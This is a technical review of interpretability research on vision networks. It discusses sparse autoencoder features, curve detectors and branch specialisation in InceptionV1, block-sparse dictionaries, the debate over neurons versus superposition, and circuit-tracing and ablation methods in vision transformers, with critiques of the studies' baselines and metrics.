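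That branch holds most of the layer's *curve detectors*, neurons that respond most to a curved line in one preferred orientation and less as the line turns away from it. Researchers measured these orientations by recording each neuron's response to artificial curves of every orientation and several radii. A curve has an inside and an outside, so it must turn a full 360 degrees before it looks the same again. Together, the curve detectors cover most of this range but leave gaps where no neuron responds strongly.

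The known structure of InceptionV1 provides a specific test for an SAE. The SAE should find the known curve detectors, and most of their weight should fall on the 5×5 branch.

### Connections between features

Features in neighbouring layers can also be compared with the weights that connect the layers. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of neurons or directions together with the weights between them. Let $W(u,v)$ be the matrix of weights from a position in one layer to the position $u$ steps across and $v$ steps down in the next. If $d_i$ is the atom of a feature in the lower layer and $e_j$ holds the encoder weights of a feature in the upper one, their connection is

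$$w_{ij}(u,v) = e_j^{\top}\, W(u,v)\, d_i .$$

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first lower neuron has weights of 2 and 0 to the upper neurons, and the second has weights of −1 and 1. For $d_i = e_j = (0.6, 0.8)$, the upper neurons receive $2 \times 0.6 - 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.8$, so the connection between the two features is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. This is positive even though one of the four neuron weights is negative.

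The formula is an approximation because a ReLU follows each convolution. It is exact only while no neuron along the path switches on or off. In InceptionV1, $W$ can also be a product of two matrices with another ReLU between them. For example, a small convolution reduces the 512 channels entering mixed4c to 24 before the 5×5 filters.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) describes an alternative that uses ablation. The method removes the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature most similar to that vector. This accounts for the ReLUs, but unlike the weights, the result depends on the image.

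An SAE never uses the information in the offsets $u$ and $v$. The car neuron from *Zoom In* detects windows above wheels because its weights from window neurons are positive towards the top of its filter and those from wheel neurons are positive towards the bottom. The filters therefore encode the arrangement of an object's parts, and we can still recover it from a dictionary trained on single positions by computing the connections afterwards.

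Curves allow a strict version of this test. Olah and colleagues found that a curve neuron receives positive weights from earlier curve neurons of similar orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. A new curve feature from an SAE should show the same pattern, rotated to match its own orientation. If it responded to the right drawings but lacked this pattern, it would probably be a by-product of other features.

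### Curves that no single neuron detects

Gorton's 2024 study tested responses rather than weights. It covered the five earliest layers that the circuits researchers had examined, using about 5 billion activation vectors for each SAE. For mixed3b, the main SAE took input only from the 5×5 branch and had eight times as many features as the branch has channels. On the artificial curves, some features closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the known neurons respond to.

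So the SAE reproduced the known structure, but the features in the gaps between neurons' preferred orientations are more ambiguous. A curve halfway between two preferred orientations activates both neurons moderately, and representing it with a single atom lowers the L1 penalty, as it did for the vector (3, 4). An L1 SAE with spare atoms will therefore tend to put one in the gap whether or not later layers process that orientation separately.

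Examining the atoms could settle this. A gap feature is an interpolation if its weight falls on the two neighbouring curve neurons, but if it also draws on neurons nobody could interpret, it represents something that a neuron-by-neuron inspection would miss. Gorton gives an example of the second kind from an earlier layer, a detector of brightness gradients. The neuron that contributes most to it is conv2d1 neuron 44, which researchers had been unable to classify. The SAE splits this neuron's activity among brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and striped textures.

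The best-known polysemantic curve neuron is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

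This trend looks like a mixture splitting into its components, but the L1 penalty would produce the same trend even if the double curve were a genuine unit of the network. The double-curve feature is active whenever either single-curve feature is, so by Dorrell's analysis an L1 objective removes it, just as it removes a "dog" feature when there is also a "labrador" feature. A TopK SAE doesn't have this bias, so it would be a better test.

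Later layers receive a single number from neuron 359, so they can distinguish the two curves only by combining that number with the outputs of other neurons. If their weights do this, the two single-curve features are part of the network's computation. The double curve is the better description if later neurons respond alike to both curves.

Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov repeated the training from a second random seed, so it is also unknown how many of these features would return.

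### What strong positions leave out

Most positions in InceptionV1 show background and produce small activations, so both researchers saved computation by favouring positions with large ones. Gorton sampled ten positions per image with probability proportional to the size of the activation. Bozoukov selected much more strictly, taking only the ten positions with the longest vectors.

The mixed4 layers have 14 × 14 = 196 positions. Suppose a dog covers 40 of them, where the activation vectors have length 3, and grass covers the other 156, where the vectors have length 1.

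| How the ten positions are chosen | Expected number on the dog |
|---|---|
| All positions equally likely | 2.0 |
| Probability proportional to length | 4.3 |
| The ten longest vectors | 10 |

With the last rule, the SAE never receives a vector of grass from this picture. A feature for grass can still form from images where grass is prominent, but the dictionary is unlikely to represent it as a background. The ten longest vectors also tend to come from neighboring positions with almost completely overlapping receptive fields, so they add less variety than vectors from ten scattered positions would.

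Selecting positions by activation strength gives the SAE rough information about objects, because it determines which positions the SAE is trained on. It also affects any claim about what a layer "specialises in". About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a dictionary trained on the most active positions in its images will contain many animal features.

The rule would have a very different effect on a vision transformer, because the longest vectors there are often the outlier tokens. An SAE trained on the ten longest vectors would learn a lot about whole scenes and little about objects at their own locations.

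### How much of a feature lies in one branch

Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches because features seemed likely to stay within the branch whose filter size suited them best. Later experiments showed that many features spread over several branches, so an SAE trained on only one branch captures only part of such a feature. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, the most specialised feature had about 80% of its weight on the 5×5 branch, while others had almost none there. A disproportionate number of the features concentrated on that branch were curve detectors, as the study of neurons had also found.

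Bozoukov extended the search to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, using TopK SAEs with 32 active features and sixteen times as many features as channels. Each SAE was trained on a whole layer, using about a billion vectors. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, Bozoukov found features for complex geometric shapes. The features in mixed4b were for animals in particular poses or places, such as facing left. Those in mixed4c were more varied, and many in mixed4d and mixed4e were specific to a species or breed. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch.

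Percentages like these need a chance level. If a direction is random, its squared length spreads evenly over the channels, so a branch with $c_b$ of a layer's $c$ channels holds $c_b/c$ of it on average. The corresponding share of the *length* (the norm) is about

$$\sqrt{c_b / c},$$

which is much larger for a small branch.

| Layer | Channels in the 5×5 branch | Channels in the layer | Norm share of a random direction |
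|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 | 480 | 0.45 |
| mixed4a | 48 | 512 | 0.31 |
| mixed4b | 64 | 512 | 0.35 |
| mixed4c | 64 | 512 | 0.35 |
| mixed4d | 64 | 528 | 0.35 |
| mixed4e | 128 | 832 | 0.39 |

Bozoukov describes an animal feature in mixed4c as specialised in the 5×5 branch because about 40% of its norm lies there. That is 16% of its squared length, compared with 12.5% on average for a random direction. About one random direction in twenty would have at least 40% of its norm in that branch, or about 400 in a dictionary of 8,192 atoms. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of specialisation.

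Real atoms also spread their weight less evenly across neurons than random directions do, which makes high shares more common. For example, if an atom has equal weights on ten neurons chosen at random from mixed4c, there is a 36% chance that at least two belong to the 5×5 branch, and two are enough for a norm share of 45%. Shuffling the branch labels of the channels and recalculating each atom's share would give a baseline that accounts for this unevenness, but not for differences in scale. If the 5×5 channels have larger activations, an SAE puts more weight on them to reduce its reconstruction error.

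Some of the reported shares exceed these chance levels. In mixed4d, the shares for features of animal parts run from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the upper end corresponds to 36% of the squared length, three times the chance level. But this leaves 64% in the other branches, so it doesn't support Bozoukov's reading that the 5×5 neurons represent the majority of these features. Gorton's 80% is further from chance. If it is a share of the norm, it corresponds to 64% of the squared length against an expected 20%, and fewer than one in a thousand of the ten-neuron atoms would reach it by chance. Gorton left negative weights out of the calculation, which makes the share more variable. The kind of feature involved is better evidence than the size of the share, since chance would not favor curve detectors.

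Bozoukov also presents a circuit in which two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, feed an animal feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The largest contribution to each of these features comes from the 5×5 branch. This would be interesting if the pattern were general, because nothing in the architecture favours it. Each branch receives the combined output of all four branches in the layer below, so the 5×5 branch of one layer has no dedicated connection to the 5×5 branch of the next.

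One circuit can't establish the pattern, however, especially without a baseline for how strongly unrelated features connect. Even the middle feature is uncertain, since Bozoukov describes it in one place as a detector of animal faces and in another as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image. Two-dimensional maps of the atoms in mixed4b and mixed4c look alike, but this similarity between whole dictionaries doesn't link particular features. A proper test would compute $w_{ij}$ for every pair of features and compare pairs within a branch to pairs across branches. This needs no new training.

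### One block for all orientations

Neurons and SAE features both divide the circle of curve orientations into pieces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that these pieces belong together and that a different kind of dictionary can recover them as one unit. The paper builds on the idea that an activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each in a low-dimensional subspace.

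A *block-sparse dictionary* groups its atoms into blocks of $b$ atoms each and approximates an activation vector as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where the $b$ rows of $D_g$ are the atoms of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, and $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose coordinate lists are longest. Sparsity applies only to the choice of blocks. Inside an active block, every coordinate can take any value, positive or negative. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which version of it. With a block of two atoms, a curve at 0 degrees might have the coordinates $(3, 0)$, one at 90 degrees $(0, 3)$ and one at 180 degrees $(-3, 0)$. All three have a length of 3, so the same block is equally active for each.

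The atoms within a block are arbitrary, because for any rotation $Q$

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^{\top})(Q D_g).$$

A rotation of this kind turns the atoms on a circle into different features in an ordinary dictionary, but only changes the coordinates within a block. A test of seed stability for blocks would therefore have to compare subspaces instead of matching atoms by cosine similarity.

For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues used a version in which the atoms of a block are perpendicular and also serve as the encoder. They gave each block 16 dimensions, far more than are needed to represent a circle. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole family, whereas each neuron and each SAE feature covered only a narrow range of orientations.

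Fel and colleagues then examined how the block's contribution changes as a curve turns through an angle $\theta$. Any closed path can be written as a sum of harmonics, where harmonic $\omega$ completes $\omega$ cycles per full turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, and the rest accounted for the other 11%. Because any closed path can be decomposed this way, they compared the spectrum with a null baseline and reported that it was far from random.

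The spectrum also shows how quickly the representation changes with orientation. If two curves differ by an angle $\Delta$, the correlation between their contributions, averaged over all orientations, is the sum of each harmonic's share times $\cos(\omega\Delta)$.

| Difference in orientation | Correlation on a plain circle | Correlation from the block's first three harmonics |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.60 |
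| 90° | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −0.53 |

The higher harmonics can raise or lower the values in the last column by at most 0.11. Curves 30 degrees apart are therefore much less alike than they would be on a plain circle, so an ordinary SAE needs more atoms to follow the path. This fits the finding that SAE features kept filling gaps between the curve neurons. The second harmonic repeats after half a turn, which may also explain an older observation that some families of neurons respond similarly to curves in opposite orientations. According to Fel and colleagues, these neurons respond mainly to the second harmonic.

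The result that one block is enough depends on the block's size. Each harmonic takes up two dimensions, so the first three need six. On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues mostly use three-dimensional blocks, and the average block occupies two to four dimensions even when it has room for sixteen. If the loops are roughly round, a three-dimensional block could hold only about two-thirds of the curve family's variance, and a second block would have to represent much of the rest. Blocks reduce the problem of arbitrary splits, but it can return if the experimenter sets the block size $b$ too low.

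Fel and colleagues offer two further arguments for blocks. One is a test on synthetic sums of known manifolds, in which blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold and a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The SAE could hardly have scored well, because the test scores one unit at a time and a single atom can capture at most half of the variance of a circle.

The other argument concerns compression. Describing which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{10} \approx 78$ bits. If each block has three atoms, an ordinary SAE of the same size would have 30 of 3,000 atoms active, and identifying them would take about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits needed for the coordinates and the reconstruction error, and found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3's activations. This is better evidence than the synthetic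 test because it uses real activations and counts the extra coordinates that larger blocks need. But the shortest description of the activations may not match the divisions that the network uses to compute.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE features are an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is plausible for the SAE features, but the curve neurons came from training InceptionV1 itself, and its ReLUs act on each neuron separately. The network therefore does divide the circle of curve orientations into pieces, at least at that step. Even if a manifold is the right description of what a layer represents, neurons can still be the right description of how the layer computes it.

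### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the original circuits researchers, argued that InceptionV1 had never needed a second dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdraws the interpretation of the two examples that had made InceptionV1 the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, is one of many co-authors of *Structuring Sparsity*, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

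The first example is neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and the spray from a fireboat activate it, and round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The whiskers and fur in the earlier synthetic images came from the optimiser, which exaggerated whatever raised the activation and drew on the many animals in ImageNet. Cammarata's team adjusted the optimiser so that its images activate the neuron more as real images do.

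If this is right, an SAE that splits the neuron into "cat face" and "car front" produces features that are easier to name but further from what the network detects. This is easy to test with the method that worked for curves. Plain drawn Vs, without fur or metal, should activate the neuron, and cat faces with round outlines should not. The explanation should also cover the cat legs that *Zoom In* listed. Images that suppress the neuron can help us form a hypothesis, but we learn less from them about how the network uses the neuron, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero before later layers receive them.

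The second example is the car signal that seemed to disappear into a group of dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover "car" from that combination, and Cammarata now finds that none do. 高 reports that gradient tracing and ablations suggested the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both cars and dogs. Their output contributes to both car and dog classes. Cammarata adds that the researchers never showed another circuit of this kind, and knows of none found since.

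Cammarata improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that each had several unrelated meanings. Cammarata argues that if a shortage of neurons had forced the original network into superposition, a network of equal size trained on the same images should have the same problem.

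This is a good argument against the idea that superposition was unavoidable, but it is weaker evidence about what the original network does. Cammarata found that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. The essay attributes the mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones. Clean neurons are also easiest to get in the last layer. In the original design it has 1,024 channels for 1,000 classes, so a network could come close to one neuron per class. Random dictionaries sometimes pass judgements like "easy to interpret", so the 99% figure needs to be compared with the same null models as any score for SAE features.

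Polysemanticity and superposition are also distinct. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways in which a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has no more features than neurons and the features are all perpendicular, but their directions don't line up with the neurons. Finding the features would then still require an SAE or a simple rotation, even though there is no superposition. Conversely, a neuron with one clear main meaning can contribute weakly to other features. Removing the two classic examples therefore takes away evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 but doesn't show that neurons are sufficient.

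The public replies so far mostly concern the essay's broader claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, quotes three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. None of these objections includes a new test of the V shape or the car circuit. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

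The measurements published since then come from language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire with Cammarata as a co-author, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Being able to interpret a few neurons is not enough to explain a prediction clearly if it depends on tens of thousands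 of them.

How far the argument applies to vision models depends on the architecture. InceptionV1's activation vectors consist of neurons, so neurons are a direct alternative to Gorton's SAE features. In a vision transformer, a patch token is a running sum of the layers' outputs, called the *residual stream*, and the neurons are instead inside the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. The sizes make this plausible for vision as well. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and all 36,864 of them write to a token with 768 entries. Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, their directions in the token would have to overlap, and separating them would still require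 some kind of dictionary.

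## Circuits and ablations in vision transformers

Researchers could check the SAE features of InceptionV1 against neurons already described by others. No comparable descriptions exist for a vision transformer, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits from the SAE features themselves. They studied three networks of similar size: a ViT trained on class labels, DINOv2 and CLIP. For each network, they trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers into a graph. In this *residual replacement model*, a list of features and an error term replace the token passed from one layer to the next. The error term is what the SAE failed to reconstruct, which they kept below 15% of the variance.

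### Hand labels for 6,600 features

Kim and colleagues first labelled 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in total, using the patches, images and classes that activated each feature most strongly. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the late ones.

They also compared features with neurons in a blind test. For each layer they drew 640 visualisations at random from both kinds and rated each one as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated features higher on average than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features stood for things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

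Random sampling and blind rating make this stronger evidence than a hand-picked gallery. But the test didn't include a dictionary with random atoms, so the raters may just have found sparse units easier to describe than dense ones. The neurons also appear to be single entries of the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects something like superposition. Testing Cammarata's case for neurons would require a comparison with neurons inside the MLPs.

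One feature in the ViT's first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when no patch border cuts through them. If the detector needs a square of 8 × 8 pixels, that square can lie in 16 × 16 = 256 positions relative to a grid of 16-pixel patches, and only 9 × 9 = 81 of them keep it inside a single patch. At a random offset, the feature would miss the corner about two times in three. The overlapping crops that Ro and colleagues used can't reveal this kind of instability, because they always shift the image by whole patches.

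Other early features resemble those known from InceptionV1. When Kim and colleagues showed the ViT drawn curves, several features in its second layer each responded to one orientation, and together they covered the full circle. They also found position detectors, which respond to a place in the frame regardless of what it shows. To identify these, they calculated the mutual information between a feature's activity and the patch's position, with a threshold of 0.05. A feature that is always active in one row of a 14 × 14 grid and inactive elsewhere would score 0.26. Calculating this score for the features that moved in the crop experiment would show how many of them respond to position rather than to their surroundings.

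### From the class score back to the first layer

To connect two features, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the first one's influence on the output passes through the second. Let $u$ be the activation of a feature, $u'$ its median over the dataset, $d$ the activation of a feature in the next layer, and $m$ the network's score for the class minus its average score for all classes. The importance of the edge from $u$ to $d$ is

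$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u').$$

For example, suppose a "round shape" feature has an activation of 5 and a median activation of 0. If each unit of it raises a "round fruit" feature by 0.4, and each unit of "round fruit" raises the class score by 0.3, the edge has an importance of 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when a change switches other features on or off.

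Kim and colleagues search for a circuit by working backwards from the last layer, where they keep the $k$ features that affect the class score most. In each earlier layer, they keep the $k$ features whose edges into the features already chosen have the largest total importance. Previous methods ranked each feature by its influence through all of its edges, which can select features that matter only through parts of the network outside the circuit.

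Attention and layer normalisation disrupt gradients during backpropagation, which makes gradients in vision transformers noisy. Kim and colleagues therefore extended the LibraGrad correction to SAE features. It prunes and rescales the backward paths so that the contributions of all features, plus a bias term, add up to the output. Kim and colleagues leave out the bias term, which reflects interactions between features.

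For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer consists mainly of green-colour features up to layer 5. Round shapes appear in layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The researchers can also replace the class score with any feature's activation. Doing this for a curve detector in the ViT produced a chain from colour contrast to lines to curves, much like the one in InceptionV1.

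*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes edges that need no gradients. It uses *transcoders*, sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and atom $d_j$, it adds $z_j d_j$ to the residual stream. A later feature $i$ with encoder weights $e_i$ therefore receives

$$z_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$$

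from it. The dot product is the same for every image, as with the weight-based connections in InceptionV1. The calculation is exact for the set of features that TopK selects on a given image, but it doesn't include a change in that set. It also follows only what stays at the same patch, so the influence that attention carries to other patches needs a separate calculation.

### How well the circuits score

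Kim and colleagues evaluate a circuit $C$ with three metrics. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the class score survives if only the circuit keeps its activations and everything else is set to its median. With $G$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model scores 12, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 10, faithfulness is (10 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 80%. *Completeness* is the same fraction for everything outside the circuit. If the model scores 3 without the circuit, completeness is 10%, which Kim and colleagues report as 1 − 10% = 90%, so that higher is better. *Causality* measures how much the circuit's features affect one another. If ablating its features in one layer lowers one later feature from 4 to 1 and another from 2 to 1, causality is the average of the two drops, 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

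They tested circuits for 1,500 ImageNet images. Each cell in the table gives the results for the ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, in that order.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9, 24.7, 25.0 | not measured |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4, 42.8, 32.4 | not measured |
| Random features | 30.2, 27.5, 27.0 | 35.6, 33.9, 31.1 |
| Features, ranked by all their edges | 64.9, 58.9, 50.7 | 46.9, 42.2, 40.3 |
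| Features, ranked by edges into the circuit | 74.2, 64.1, 52.2 | 48.6, 43.4, 43.0 |
| Features, full method with corrected gradients | 94.1, 85.1, 82.3 | 54.5, 54.8, 53.8 |

The gain in faithfulness is large. Features outperform neurons on all three networks, and correcting the gradients improves the result for CLIP by a factor of 1.6. Completeness is less informative because removing random features already gives 78% to 90%, compared with at least 99.6% for the full method.

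Each of these percentages is the area under a curve rather than a measurement of a single circuit. Kim and colleagues calculated it from circuits of eleven sizes, from no features to all of them. They do not specify the scale of the horizontal axis, but it is probably linear. The completeness curve starts at zero, so with evenly spaced sizes its area could not exceed 95%. On a linear axis, circuits with at most 1% of the features contribute 1% of the area, and half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of all features.

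The circuits they draw have three features per layer. Their ViT examples include a feature numbered 3,063, so three features are about 0.1% of the dictionary. A circuit this small could explain very little of the class score, and the 94.1% would still not drop noticeably. It would be better to print each circuit's own faithfulness beside its drawing.

Causality scores are harder to interpret. The full method scores 54.5% on the ViT, compared with 35.6% for random features. The area under the curve probably understates the difference for small circuits, because the largest random circuit and the largest selected circuit contain the same features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also compares its method with Cross-Layer Attribution, an older method designed for convolutional networks. Cross-Layer Attribution reached slightly higher causality on the ViT and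 CLIP (57.2% and 55.1%) and the same on DINOv2, but its faithfulness was only 37% to 56%. A circuit can therefore have a high causality score even if it explains the output poorly.

Part of the causality score may also come from copying. The residual stream carries each atom forward unless a later layer removes it, so ablating "green" in layer 3 lowers "green" in layer 4 even if layer 4 has computed nothing new about colour. In the Granny Smith circuit, the strongest edges joined the features with the most similar atoms in all but three pairs of neighbouring layers. Random circuits rarely contain both copies of a feature, so a better baseline would start from a random feature in the last layer and add its closest counterpart in each earlier layer.

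The best example of two features combining comes from one of the three exceptions. Two atoms in layer 3 have cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 with an atom in layer 4, and their sum has a cosine of 0.62. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two jointly produce the later feature. But another atom in layer 3 has a cosine of 0.68 with that feature on its own, so the cosines give little support for this interpretation. Ablating the two features separately and then together would test it more directly.

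The error term can also be part of a circuit. It plays a significant role between two pairs of layers in the Granny Smith example, and it appears in the circuit of a feature for the left side of an object. Such circuits depend on information that none of the labelled features describes.

### What averaging over tokens removes

Each node in these circuits is a feature's average activation over all tokens. An edge's importance is summed over all pairs of tokens, one from each layer. Combining tokens in this way makes the circuits small enough to read and lets the method run in a few seconds per image, but it discards the location of every feature.

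If a network has separate features for red, blue, cube and ball, a picture of a red cube beside a blue ball gives the same four averages as a picture of a blue cube beside a red ball, so the circuit's nodes cannot capture the difference. The tokens may well contain it, since the probe of Li, Salehi and colleagues could often detect whether two patches belonged to the same object.

Edges can disappear for the same reason. If a "grass" feature raises an "animal" feature by 3 on the animal's patches and lowers it by 3 in the background, the two effects cancel, and the graph shows no connection. Kim and colleagues argue that neighbouring tokens mostly hold redundant information, which is plausible for large uniform areas. They acknowledge that some interactions between tokens matter, and leave interactions with the class token to future work. A compromise would be to average separately over the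 object and its background, using an outline of the object, which would need only two or three nodes per feature instead of hundreds.

### Removing a single feature

Ablating one feature at individual patches keeps the location information that these circuits discard. Stevens and colleagues, whose editing formula appears in the first section, tried this on the next-to-last layer of CLIP. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to recognise 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. They selected a blue jay's wing in a photograph and found a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

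Other edits also had the effects their labels suggested. Removing the "yellow feathers" feature changed the model's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Removing a feature for the dark "necklace" on a Canada warbler's chest changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

For segmentation, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to assign a class to every patch token of DINOv2. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the predictions for the sandy area to "earth, ground" and "water", while predictions for the rest of the picture barely changed. They take this as evidence that the features are functionally independent. But setting a feature to zero changes nothing at patches where it was already zero, and only one layer of attention remains to spread the edit. Predictions for most of the picture would probably have stayed the same even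 if the features were strongly entangled in earlier layers.

These demonstrations are hand-picked and have no success rate. They also rely on newly trained classifiers, so they don't show whether CLIP or DINOv2 itself uses the information. The probes in the crop experiment have the same limitation.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a similar intervention on the ViT's own classifier. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature in layer 9. They found and removed one misleading feature of this kind for each of seven classes. They tested how often the network gave a higher class score to a picture of the real object than to a picture with only the misleading detail. The average rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, while overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses the entire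 training set of each class reached 91.7%, so removing one feature per class, found in a single image, achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

This is good evidence that the network relied on those directions across many images. It would be stronger with a control that removes another feature from the same circuit, such as "wheel", and changes the token's length by about as much.

### What an ablation proves about meaning

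An ablation that changes the output does not confirm the feature's label. In the blue jay example, the feature could stand for blue feathers, blue in general or the barred pattern of a jay's wing, any of which could explain the new prediction. One can distinguish between these by writing down several predictions before making the edit. If the feature stands for blue feathers, suppressing it should lower the scores for other blue species but not for red ones, and the feature should activate little on a blue car. The edit itself can also reveal that a label is too narrow. Suppressing a DINOv2 feature that looked like "car" also removed a van from the segmentation.

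A network may use a feature even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a class score equals the larger of two activations, both of which are 5. Removing either one leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the features one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. This is a realistic concern for large dictionaries, where several features can represent the same thing.

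The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. Stevens and colleagues suppress a feature, while Kim and colleagues set it to its median over the dataset. For a feature that is active in most images, the median is above zero, so the two methods measure different effects. Removing the feature entirely can also produce a token unlike any the later layers normally receive.

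An ablation also cannot identify what caused a feature to activate. Removing the "despair" feature that Han and colleagues found would show how it affects CLIP's output, but not that spilled pills had activated it. Explaining a feature requires both tracing its activation back to the input and intervening to measure its downstream effects.

*From Activation to Intervention* proposes changing a representation along one atom and reconstructing an image from the result, so that the effect of the edit is visible. This helps with colour and texture features, which often respond to the same patches and so cannot be told apart from a gallery. If stripes stay but change colour, the feature represents colour. The method distinguished such features across several datasets and vision encoders. It can also express a change to the class token as a combination of a few patch-level atoms, which connects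 a high-level concept to simpler patterns. However, the reconstructed image also depends on the network that generates it, which may add details that usually accompany a colour or texture. Reconstructing the same edit with two different networks would help to expose such additions.

### Carrying an ablation to another seed

The residual replacement study doesn't include a second SAE seed in its main results or appendix. A circuit with three features in each of eleven layers has 33 nodes. If each node had a 90% chance of reappearing in a dictionary trained with a new seed, independently of the others, all 33 would reappear only about 3% of the time. Important features may reappear more often than average, but the faithfulness of one circuit can't establish that.

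Li tested whether the effect of a single ablation persists when the seed changes, using the pass criterion described in the section on scores and baselines. For each network and layer, Li trained five SAEs, whose seeds determined both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each one with a feature in each of the other four, for a total of 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs. For each pair, Li compared the effects of ablating the two features on all the tokens the network returned for 500 new images.

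| Vision network and layer | Cosines of atoms and encoder weights both above 0.7 | Effect carries over | Effect carries over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many atoms | 79% | 70% | 58% |

The first two percentage columns refer to pairs, and the last to the sampled features. The rows may differ for several reasons. The DINOv2 dictionary in layer 6 uses far more active features per token than the others, and in language models this is associated with lower agreement. Dictionary size also matters, since in layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs passed with the full 6,144 atoms, compared with 70% with half as many.

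The results were similar on 500 further images and when Li compared only the single vector that summarises an image. But the shares could rise with more varied training data. Each SAE was trained for roughly eighty passes over only 4,000 photographs, or about a million DINOv2 tokens, whereas Fel and colleagues had more than 250 million tokens.

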